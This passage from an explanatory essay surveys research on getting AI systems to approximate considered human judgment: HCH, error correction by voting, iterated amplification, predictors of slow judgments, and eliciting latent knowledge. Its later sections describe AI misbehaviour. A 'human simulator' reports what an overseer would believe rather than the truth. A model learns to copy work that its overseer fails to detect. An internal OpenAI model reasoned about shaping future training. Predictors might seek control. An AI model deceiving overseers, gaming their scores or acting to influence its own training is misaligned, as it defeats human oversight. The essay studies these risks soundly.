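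Another precaution is to limit what each person reads. Christiano doubts that HCH would be universal if people had to read arbitrarily complex material, because such material is likely to make them behave badly. He imagines giving them only inputs they can handle sensibly. However, people have some knowledge that they can apply only to long inputs, and a tree with this limit cannot use it. Even with the limit, a team might behave badly in some exotic situation that no individual member would recognise as unusual.

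### Errors and corrections

People also make ordinary mistakes. If each step in a tree has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and nobody checks anything, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about one in 22,000.

Checking can prevent this, but checkers also make mistakes. Christiano compares the situation to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if the correcting step removes more errors than it adds.

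For example, suppose each answer depends on one answer from the layer below, which is wrong with probability p. The overseer gets three independent versions of it and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong if at least two versions are, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or roughly 3p² when p is small. If the overseer also bungles the vote with probability ε, the error rate one layer up is

p′ ≈ ε + 3p².

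With ε at 0.1%, the error rate settles at about 0.1003%, however many layers the tree has. In general, it settles where p′ equals p, which gives p = (1 ± √(1 − 12ε))/6. The square root is real only if ε is at most 1/12, or about 8%. If people get the vote wrong more often than that, the errors grow from layer to layer.

The 8% limit shrinks quickly when an answer depends on more than one other answer. If ten answers from below must all be right, the formula becomes p′ ≈ ε + 30p² and the limit falls to 1/120. If 1,000 must be right, it falls to 1/12,000, and a person who makes a mistake once in 1,000 questions is far above it. Using more versions raises the limit a great deal. A majority of five fails with a probability of about 10p³, so the limit for 1,000 answers becomes about 0.4%, and the same person's error rate is below it.

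All of this depends on the versions being independent. When the overseer asks J the same question three times, the replies are three samples of what one person would write, so they share any blind spot that person has. If all versions go wrong together on 0.1% of steps, voting can't remove those errors, and the chance of 1,000 correct steps is back at 37% however many versions vote.

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he is struck by an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If this happens to one copy of him by chance, the other copies can outvote it. But voting makes failure more likely if something in the situation would give most of the copies the same urge. Christiano treats resisting such situations as a separate problem, called security amplification.

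*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* reports that a 2025 language-model system called MAKER completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. A program could verify the answer to each step. A less reliable check can also work, provided that it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and that repeated checks don't fail together. When language models do the checking, the second condition is the harder one to meet. It can fail with people too. Jain and colleagues found that people tend to rely too much on an AI assistant's verdict, so three people who have read the same verdict are worth fewer than three independent votes.

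### Philosophical mistakes

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that reflection reliably removes errors in philosophy. Scientists can use experiments to correct their errors, and mathematicians can use proofs. Dai argues that when people can't easily check their ideas, their views tend to diverge, as in politics and religion. More calls to J wouldn't fix that if J's answers come from someone who reasons the same way. Dai thinks we know very little about what makes philosophical progress possible, and that it would probably take decades to understand it well enough to build it into a machine.

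People may also reason well only because of limits on what they can do. For example, someone might want to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't do this, so they keep thinking and eventually realise that the plan was a bad idea. An overseer with J has fewer such limits, since J can find the most persuasive case for whatever the overseer would like to believe.

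Dai also asks how anyone could become confident that such a system reasons well. One approach is to work out what good reasoning is and then prove that the system approximates it, but Dai doesn't see how to do this if the system contains a machine-learned imitation of a person. Another is to define good reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude in a safe and supportive environment, and then show that the system reaches similar conclusions. But nobody can observe where an ideal philosophical discussion would end up, and the system might still differ from the group on rare questions.

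Christiano replied that this asks for too much. An AI system needs to be competent and to keep people in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it doesn't need to know what they would value after ideal reflection. Christiano gave the example of a toaster built by an engineer who is less capable than its owner. If the owner watches the engineer build the toaster and then tests it, the owner can reasonably use it without a philosophical theory of toaster design.

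Dai was not persuaded. It should be easy to show that a toaster doesn't influence its owner's reasoning, but much harder to show this for a complex system that nobody designed to be easy to analyse. Dai also thought that an AI system unable to work out a person's reflective values would probably be incompetent in other ways. Christiano's reply does lower the standard for J, because "Keep people in control and ask them later" is much easier to get right than a complete theory of value. But that answer protects people only if J can tell whether they are really in control, including whether they have been manipulated.

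### Good people in a Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His replies are in good Chinese, but he understands none of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) applies the example to values. If one of his replies is a meal order, the man can't make it reflect his own taste. Similarly, a system made of good people can do harm if nobody in it understands what the whole system is doing.

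Capability amplification is Christiano's term for making a weak reasoner stronger, typically by combining many copies of it. Yudkowsky considers copies that each live for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole problem, which he calls a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday analogy. They might do it by mechanically carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understands, but then their good intentions would not affect what the program does.

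A second example concerns AlphaGo, which could improve by learning from its own searches because the rules of Go determine who won. If a network instead improves its moves somewhat by thinking longer, and another is trained to reproduce the result, repeating this without using who won as a training signal can only produce networks as good as the first would have become by thinking forever. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the original reasoner could already become very smart in the limit, which is the universality question again.

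Christiano, whose replies appear alongside Yudkowsky's text, agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even with short working days. In this view, bad behaviour comes from processes in the system that optimise for the wrong thing, not simply from combining good parts. The aim is therefore to start with agents that contain no such process and combine them without creating one. Christiano accepted that a tree of good agents could still create one, and that the method would then have failed.

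Both thought the answer depended partly on whether intellectual work can be split up, and Christiano wanted to settle that by experiment. The Hessian-free example couldn't be used for such an experiment in 2018, because inventing algorithms was far beyond machine learning. AI systems now do original mathematics, as the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show. But this doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether people who each understand only a fragment could have done the same work.

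### Whether hard problems divide into small ones

Wentworth bases his scepticism on ordinary organisations. Some work divides very well, as on production lines and in competitive markets. But a scheme that relies on division for everything has to keep dividing each part until one person can handle each piece, and a single part that can't be divided can spoil the result.

Dai was also sceptical of HCH but questioned the comparison. In economic theory, much of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people wanting different things, whereas the copies in HCH share the same values and work for free. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people had many coordination problems even when everyone seemed to want the same thing, because it is hard to know what matters for other people's work.

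The members of one shared house had this problem during the Covid pandemic. They trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiating stopped. The price let each of them see how much their plans would affect the others, which they couldn't learn from good intentions alone. Members of an HCH tree would need some equivalent, and would have to invent it from inside the tree.

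Critics of Wentworth point out that adding people to a project usually helps, even if each new person helps less than the last. That is a good reply to the claim that dividing up hard problems never works, but HCH depends on division working for nearly all of them.

Experiments on this have been small. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one, run from September to November 2018, in which people worked on programming problems for ten minutes each. Each player then handed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The players solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document and needed the whole ten minutes to read it. The relay worked best when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser said little could be concluded,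 because the failures may have been due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Ought, a research organisation that studied this kind of division, ran a more controlled test (Ought, 2020). An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did. The main analysis covered 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones, and 2,722 judgments.

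| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy | Claims passed that were true | True claims that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because Ought chose after the fact, separately for each row, the passing mark and the way of combining judgments. With a different but natural choice, accuracy in the last row falls to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought could not tell whether the two kinds of argument really differed in accuracy.

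Few true claims passed, partly because every step of the argument had to pass. The longer arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges reject a sound step one time in five, about 39% of true claims get through.

The judges also shared a bias toward believing what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Ought examined nine false claims that had wrongly passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. Extra judges might not have helped, since they would all have seen the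 same incomplete evidence.

Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread too widely. A reviewer can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence, and a few short quotations don't capture that. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases and hoped people would one day use them to judge claims about entire collections of books, but the trees in this experiment had at most two levels.

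## Training imperfect predictors of slow judgment

No program predicts people perfectly, and few people would spend two days on each of 10,000 training questions. In 2018, two groups of researchers tried to approximate considered judgment with ordinary machine learning. One group trained a model to imitate a person who could ask the model for help. The other combined many quick judgments with a few slow ones to predict what people would conclude if they thought longer.

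### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a method in which a model, X, learns to answer questions with the help of a person, H. H asks X a fixed number of sub-questions, one at a time, and then writes an answer to the original question. X learns to give the same answer by itself. Together, H and X are a small version of R[J], with X in place of J.

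At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then use X's replies to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and so on. As long as H with X's help does better than X alone, X has better answers to imitate.

H would have to answer a great many questions for this to work, so a second model, H′, learns to do H's part. Four processes run at the same time:

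1. H answers random questions with X's help, and the system records each sub-question, each reply and the final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H does next, whether that is asking a sub-question or giving the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from process 3 in a single step, without asking anything.

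H′ should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies.

H has to keep answering questions throughout training, because H′ must predict how H responds to X's replies, and those replies change as X improves. In the early records H mostly receives nonsense, and often the only sensible response is to give up, so an H′ trained only on those records would learn little about combining good replies. X's training target also keeps changing, so H′ uses replies from an average of X's recent versions, which seemed to make training more stable.

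### Five toy problems

In the experiments, H was a short program rather than a person. The five problems included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and tracking an item through repeated shuffles of 64 items.

Suppose the question is where an item ends up after 13 rounds of the same shuffle. H asks X where it is after six rounds, asks where an item in that position would be after another six, and looks up the last round. Six rounds split into three and three, and H can work out three rounds without X's help. X therefore learns to answer questions about two and three rounds first, then four to seven, and eventually up to 63.

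This resembles the proof that J plays perfect chess, but here each stage adds errors. X was always less accurate than the assisted H′ it imitated. On each new level of difficulty, the assisted H′ was slightly less accurate than X was on the level below, because H′ needed several correct replies at once.

For the shortest-route problem, H used a version of the search strategy that Christiano had proposed for J. To find the first step towards a destination, H asked X for one, got a second suggestion that was sometimes a random neighbouring point, and kept the better of the two. The random points provide the small amount of independent work the strategy needs.

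X learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification called H only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, but used about twice as much computation per question.

These results show that training can be stable and need few consultations when somebody already knows how to split the problem. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems, and realistic tasks would probably need many more consultations. The researchers chose the training questions so that every sub-question had a reasonable chance of appearing among them. In Christiano's earlier construction, Predict() generated a matching set of questions, but here the designers have to create one themselves.

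Iterated amplification drops several other conditions of the perfect-predictor case. X only approximates the assisted human, so J = R[J] no longer holds exactly. Hubinger notes that the process reaches HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. H can ask only a fixed number of sub-questions, rather than as many as fit into a few days. X also learns from H′ rather than from H, so even if it imitates H′ perfectly, it reproduces any mistakes in how H′ models H.

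Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications to also use the assisted human's judgments as a reward for X to maximise. X would then no longer be just a predictor, and it might learn to seek the reward itself.

### Amplification with current models

Language models can now split up a task as well as answer its parts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses this to handle texts too long for a model to read at once. The model is given only the length of the text and a short extract. It writes a program that cuts up the text and calls further models on the pieces.

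One of their tests asks about pairs of entries in a long list, and nearly every pair matters to the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself, 58 with one layer of helpers and 76 with three. But on questions about large collections of computer code, it scored 62 with one layer, 66 with two and 58 with three. Christiano's hope that human trees are universal depends on deeper trees giving better answers, and these trees of models did so only on the first kind of question.

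Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a much larger model working in this way, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. They focused on teaching it how to split the text and what to ask, which is what H′ learns in iterated amplification.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach a model when to hand sub-tasks to copies of itself. The trained models could do tasks much harder than those they had trained on. It is difficult to decide when to reward a copy, because the sub-tasks a model invents have no answer key. A program or another language model therefore judges whether each copy succeeded.

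*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use fewer of these verdicts. Before the model hands a sub-task to a copy of itself, it writes a short list of criteria for success, and it later scores the copy's work against that list. The outside judge's verdicts are used only to teach the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones.

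They tested this on text games that require several agents to coordinate. A small model succeeded in 65% of the games, compared with 52% using Gandhi and colleagues' method and 39% using reinforcement learning without delegation. Calls to the judge fell from about 148,000 to 36,000. When the model used its own criteria without being trained to write them, it succeeded in only 51% of games. Training it to write them raised this to 60%, and a separate reward for useful delegation raised it to 65%. So the model's own verdicts could replace most of the judge's, but only after the model had learned from the judge.

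The company Deep Cogito describes its training method as "iterated distillation and amplification". Its model reasons at length about a problem and then learns to reach the result with less reasoning. According to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the largest model matched DeepSeek R1, another open model, while using 60% shorter reasoning.

None of these systems has a person in H's position, so they drop the overseer as well as the perfect predictor. In the text games, a program checks whether the whole task succeeded, whereas iterated amplification was meant for work where no such check exists. The results are good evidence that models can learn to divide up work, but they don't indicate whether the answers approach anyone's considered judgment.

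Some tasks may not be divisible into smaller parts. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing supervision among experts in different fields. A specialist who can't give the right answer to a question may still be able to rule out a wrong answer that falls within their field.

### Many quick judgments and a few slow ones

A student may find an online lecture useful after watching 30 seconds of it, then spend five hours checking the facts and find it full of errors. Collecting millions of five-hour ratings is impractical, but 30-second ratings are quick to collect and sometimes agree with the slow ones. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to train programs to predict when the quick and slow ratings would agree.

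They collected judgments on two kinds of question. Fermi questions, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles, call for a rough estimate, and people had to answer them without looking anything up. For the other kind, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they could search online. The correct answers for these statements came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

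For a Fermi question, each volunteer gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60 seconds, and could revise it again over another 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Even the slowest judgments therefore took at most about four minutes for Fermi questions and eight for political statements. The data contained 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements.

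The programs had to predict a particular person's final probability estimate. The score was the average squared error, so lower was better. Predicting 0.7 for someone who ended at 0.9, for example, gave a squared error of 0.04.

| Method | Fermi questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns about people and questions | 0.136 | 0.130 |
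| Matrix method, as used for predicting film ratings | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |

The gains were small. The root-mean-square error fell from 37 percentage points to 31 on Fermi questions, and from 37 to 35 on political statements. The regression that did best used neither the identity of the person judging nor the wording of the question. It could predict a judgment only if other people had already judged the same question, but an overseer most needs predictions for questions that nobody has looked at.

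Knowing the right answers wasn't enough to predict people's judgments either. A program that had the correct answers and predicted that everyone would be certain of them scored 0.216 on Fermi questions, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong. When the program instead predicted the average response to true statements for every true statement, and the average response to false statements for every false one, it scored about 0.11 on both tasks. On political statements this beat every real method, so a model that knew more about the world could have done better.

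Evans and colleagues blamed their dataset for most of the trouble. The slow judgments were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, so a program could learn little about the effect of thinking longer. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to tell differences in skill from chance. The dataset also had too few questions for a program to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it difficult. A single probability also carries little information, since people were nearly certain about many questions and close to 50% on many others.

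This approach avoids predictions that depend on themselves only because the people work without J. They have a few minutes and at most a search engine, so even a perfect predictor of their answers would give no better judgments than a volunteer reaches in eight minutes.

### What the labels cost

The researchers also hid most of the slow judgments from the programs, to imitate a project that could collect only a few. This lets us compare the human work and accuracy of different mixtures. The table below gives the regression error and the hours of human work per 1,000 Fermi answers, assuming people use all the time allowed.

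| How long people spend on each question | Human time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All 255 seconds on every question | 71 hours | 0.098 |
| 255 seconds on 10%, 75 on 30%, 15 on the rest | 16 hours | 0.107 |
| 255 seconds on 3%, 75 on 7%, 15 on the rest | 7 hours | 0.114 |
| 15 seconds on every question | 4 hours | not measured |
| No human work (always predict 50%) | none | 0.138 |

With slow judgments on 3% of questions, the project needs about a tenth of the human time and keeps 60% of the improvement over always predicting 50%. For political statements, the time saved is the same, and the project keeps about 70% of the improvement, though that improvement is smaller to begin with. Seven hours of slow judgments alone would cover only about 100 questions.

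Quick judgments can't replace all of the slow ones, however. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes a pilot study in which models did better, on the same budget, with about two quick judgments for every slower one than with about ten. In the pilot, people's accuracy rose from 59% for their quickest judgments to 79% for their slowest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on political statements. On the political statements, people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their judgments tended to get worse by squared error with more time.

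The possible savings are larger for the judgments that AI companies use in training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a quick comparison of two AI answers took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts took over an hour for each comparison of pieces of professional work. That is at least 12 times as long as a quick comparison, and possibly more than 360 times as long.

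But quick ratings help only if they roughly agree with careful ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) summarises psychological research in which immediate judgments rely on obvious features, such as a text's fluency. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of AI answers. A predictor that learns mainly from such ratings may learn that longer answers are better, and collecting more of them would only make it more confident in that prediction.

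Quick ratings can also be hard to predict. The same study pooled everyone's ratings from the start of their conversations to estimate how much each feature of an answer, such as its length, raised or lowered ratings. It then used these estimates to predict which of two later answers a person would prefer. The predictions were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method was simple, and a better one might predict more accurately from the same ratings.

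### How well models predict experts now

Evans and colleagues also wanted to use researchers' opinions of machine-learning papers, but too few researchers volunteered. Conference reviews now supply such opinions in large numbers. For *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) built a dataset of 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Their best model predicted 68% of the decisions correctly. The best general-purpose model they tried got 66%, and a simple formula based on features such as length and the number of references to figures got 61%. A model with more training data reached 77% on papers from a wider range of conferences.

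Perfect accuracy is not a realistic benchmark for these results, because reviewers often disagree. Another conference, NeurIPS, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Konan and colleagues estimate from this that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

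The model's accuracy also varied widely between papers. It was fairly reliable on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, but close to chance on those in the middle, where another opinion would be most useful. But the model gives a usable measure of its confidence. It was at least 70% confident on about a third of the ICLR papers, and it was right on nearly 80% of those. An overseer could leave such cases to the model and study the rest, much as Hubinger suggests having the human answer more often when the model is uncertain.

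Accuracy dropped sharply between 2025 and 2026, and models that had seen only papers up to 2025 did poorly on the newer ones. Christiano's construction assumes the log is always up to date. In a field that changes this fast, a predictor whose log is a year old is noticeably worse.

Much of the model's prediction may also come from how a paper looks rather than from the research itself. When Konan and colleagues shrank a whole paper into a single image, a similar model could read only about 30% of the text, yet accuracy fell by just 2.2 percentage points. Relying on appearance works well enough on ordinary submissions, because careful researchers tend to produce careful figures. It could fail badly if authors, or AI systems, started designing papers to score well with the predictor. Training the models to reason before giving a verdict didn't help; those versions scored only 55% to 56% on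 ICLR papers.

General-purpose models can also write reviews and give scores without special training. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared their scores for 504 ICLR papers with the average score from human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that average, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, and a human reviewer left out of the average reached 0.835. This comparison makes Claude look better than it is, because a program that gave every paper a middling score would often be closer to the average than a reviewer with strong opinions. A harder test is whether Claude scores a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one, which it did about 71% of the time.

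Other models' scores were much too high. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two open models gave them 7.9. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that, for 41 accounting papers, a model's scores for correctness helped predict which ones would appear in a leading journal within two years, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The study concludes that models can check a paper before a person reads it but can't replace the human referee. It adds that human referees also find importance hard to judge.

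The results for professional work are similar. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to compare pieces of work as experts in 44 occupations would. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. On business-school cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a correlation of 0.54 between automated scores and expert graders' scores, close to the graders' agreement with one another. On these tests, models agree with experts almost as much as experts agree with one another, but experts who disagree may each have good reasons, whereas a model may make the same mistake every time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

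Agreement is much higher on small, factual questions. Experts are nearly unanimous on the criteria in *MKA* (2026), such as whether a report contains a required figure. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people labelled 732 items of this kind, and an automated judge gave the same label on 96.9% of them. This supports one part of iterated amplification, since H′ has to predict small judgments. It doesn't show that a model can predict which small questions an expert would ask.

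Even 96.9% agreement with people is too low for a long chain of judgments. If errors are independent, the judge would agree with people on every item in a chain of 100 only about 4% of the time. A majority vote among repeated runs would help very little, because in a separate check the judge gave 553 of 556 items the same label in all three runs.

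## What a trained predictor may learn instead

When an automated judge gives the same label as people on 96.9% of items, the score doesn't show which procedure it learned for producing labels. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match recorded answers. Several quite different procedures can match the same answers, and they may disagree on a question that nobody can check.

### The honest reporter and the human simulator

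*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, imagines an AI system that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses the example to explain a limit of such predictions. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the predicted picture can be the same as if the diamond had never moved. But to predict pictures well, the system needs a model of the whole vault, including the parts the camera never shows. The system may therefore have latent knowledge of the theft, meaning information inside the system that doesn't appear in its output.

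Suppose the overseer trains the system to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" Training might produce an *honest reporter*, which reports the system's own estimate of where the diamond is. It might instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what the overseer would conclude and reports that.

The overseer has records from 10,000 nights. Somebody opened the vault every morning, so all the recorded answers are correct. On night 10,001, a thief installs a screen and nobody opens the vault.

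| Nights | Diamond | Video | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Overseer writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 in training | present | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 in training | gone | empty stand | no | no | no |
| Night 10,001 | gone | diamond | no | yes | yes |

Both procedures answer every training question correctly, so testing them on those 10,000 nights cannot distinguish them. If the overseer adds night 10,001 to the records, training will penalise the honest reporter for its correct answer.

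Better checks rule out some simulators but not all. Suppose the overseer adds records of 50 nights when a guard found a screen. A simulator that predicts the overseer's judgment from the video alone gets those nights wrong, but one that predicts what the overseer would write after hearing from the guard still matches all 10,050 records. Its answers differ from the honest reporter's when a thief leaves a glass copy that the guard can't distinguish from a diamond.

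This is awkward for considered judgment, because Christiano's Predict() is a human simulator by design. J(Q) is whatever the overseer would write. A perfect predictor might represent the diamond as stolen and still return "yes", if the overseer would write "yes" after two days of work. Asking J whether the picture could be fake may not help, since the answer is also a prediction of what someone with the same evidence would write. The answer is wrong even though J = R[J] holds. Christiano never claimed that J would contain facts for which the overseer has no evidence, but in the vault example the predictor itself may represent the missing fact.

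### Informed oversight

Christiano's posts on informed oversight consider an overseer who must score a piece of work without knowing what the model used to produce it. Suppose a model submits a short story that lightly rewords an obscure one. The overseer has never read the original and gives the story high marks for originality. Being a better writer than the model doesn't help, because the overseer needs to know where the story came from.

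Such scores teach the model to copy. Suppose an original story earns 6 points on average, a copied one earns 9 if the overseer doesn't notice, and a detected copy earns nothing. If the overseer detects one copy in 20, copying earns 8.55 points on average. Copying earns more than original writing as long as the overseer detects fewer than a third of copies.

The same gap can lead an overseer to give good work a low rating. A model may recommend an unusual treatment because it has found a sound argument that the overseer hasn't seen, and the overseer may reject the recommendation. The model then learns to recommend what looks right to someone who doesn't know the argument.

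An honest reporter would solve the problem of the copied story, since the overseer could ask where the story came from. It might not be enough in the case of the treatment, because what a network has learned may be spread over millions of numbers, with no argument in words to report. Somebody would then have to reconstruct an argument, which Christiano hopes a universal tree of people could do. Shah and colleagues' standard for amplified oversight also requires this reconstruction.

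### Whether good prediction needs a goal

A predictor might also give accurate answers only while doing so serves some other aim. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that strong prediction could lead to this. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* before rejecting it. In their reconstruction, predicting people very well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, and those decisions need a goal, namely an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of humanity and its resources, so the argument concludes that the part of the system that directs its attention will recognise this and try to take control.

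Cohen and Hutter reply that this part, which they call the subagent, needs some model of what its actions do. In the simpler of two models, an action affects only the calculation in progress, as when directing attention to a particular place makes the prediction more accurate. The more complicated model adds the ways a calculation could affect the outside world before it finishes, for example through a hardware fault. Engineers build computers to prevent such effects, so the subagent has never observed one. Both models fit its experience, and a learner that favours simple explanations will settle on the first, which gives the subagent no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

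Cohen and Hutter argue that a subagent needs more than a model of the Earth to choose between actions. Even if a system able to predict people must already have such a model, including of the computer it runs on, the model covers only what actually happens. The subagent must also know what would happen if it did something else, and the model doesn't specify how to insert a hypothetical action. That takes an extra rule, which makes the model more complicated.

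This is a good argument when training scores each prediction separately. It is weaker for iterated amplification, where the model's replies influence what the person writes and the model then learns from that writing. If training scored a whole chain of replies together, the effects of early replies on later answers would affect the score, and the simpler model would miss them. Self-fulfilling predictions are one way a system could use such effects to raise its score.

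At least one trained model has reasoned about consequences far outside the current calculation. OpenAI reports that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it reasoned about how training might favour one forecast over another, and in others it wrote requests to exclude its outputs from training. This shows that a model can learn to represent such effects, but it doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, who defend only training a model to imitate a person.

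Their positive argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A model that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

That argument is reassuring about a model that imitates an ordinary person, but the target of Predict() is a person with unlimited access to J, and no such person has ever existed. A model that imitates well on average can also still make a disastrous mistake in one rare situation. And because the argument concerns extinction, it doesn't protect against the human simulator, which imitates the overseer perfectly on night 10,001.

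### A stranger worry about the prior

Christiano suggested in 2016 that an aim could enter through the predictor's prior. A program like Predict(), which considers every explanation of its data, will consider some odd ones. In one of them, intelligent beings elsewhere guess that somebody is using a predictor on data like ours, and they broadcast data that matches. Once the predictor relies on this explanation, they insert a few well-timed errors that serve their interests. Christiano thinks it possible, but not likely, that the argument is correct for the systems people will build.

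Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to pick our world from all the important and exploitable ones, and then the right place in it to take data from. An explanation that draws a world directly from the same collection also needs those two choices, but it doesn't need the beings. If the beings add 20 bits to the length of an explanation, it starts out about a million (2²⁰) times less likely than the one without them, and data that both predict equally well can't change that ratio.

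The dispute is about whether including the beings makes the explanation longer. It might make it shorter if "whatever such beings would want to influence" were a compact way of describing important and exploitable worlds. Cohen and Hutter doubt this, because the beings would also have to be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they couldn't verify. They add that if the explanation with beings were simpler, we should also accept it as the explanation of our own observations. Nobody can calculate the two lengths, but that last point shifts the burden of proof onto Christiano's side.

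### Conditioning predictive models

Hubinger and colleagues ask how one could safely use a predictor without extracting its latent knowledge. They propose *conditioning*, which means giving the predictor an observation and asking what else one would observe if that observation were real. For example, one could give it the start of a researcher's project and ask for the results a year later. To predict the results, it has to infer what the researcher would have done in between.

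They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. Because prediction is a simple objective, they expect it to be easier to train a system that really pursues it than one that really pursues a complicated objective. The predictor they have in mind makes each output the best prediction available at that moment, so it wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to make later predictions easier, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

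The user can supply observations but not facts, because an observation such as a news article can be fake, and the model's predictions will account for that possibility. The model also infers the likely causes of an observation, which may surprise the user. For example, if the observation is that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

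Their most serious worry is that the model may predict the output of another AI system without the user realising it. Suppose someone asks for a brilliant research paper from 2040, and the model assigns a 30% chance to AI systems writing research by then. Suppose also that a paper this good would appear half the time if they do, and 1% of the time if only people write papers. Given such a paper, the probability that AI systems are writing research rises from 30% to about 96%. The user wanted a wise human's work but has probably received a prediction of what an unknown, possibly malign AI system would write. Since OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, a very good mathematics paper with a recent date has been enough to raise the suspicion that an AI system wrote it.

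Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing conditions that point to human authors. All of this assumes that the model is a predictor. They list other possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They are also unsure whether models are still predictors after further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

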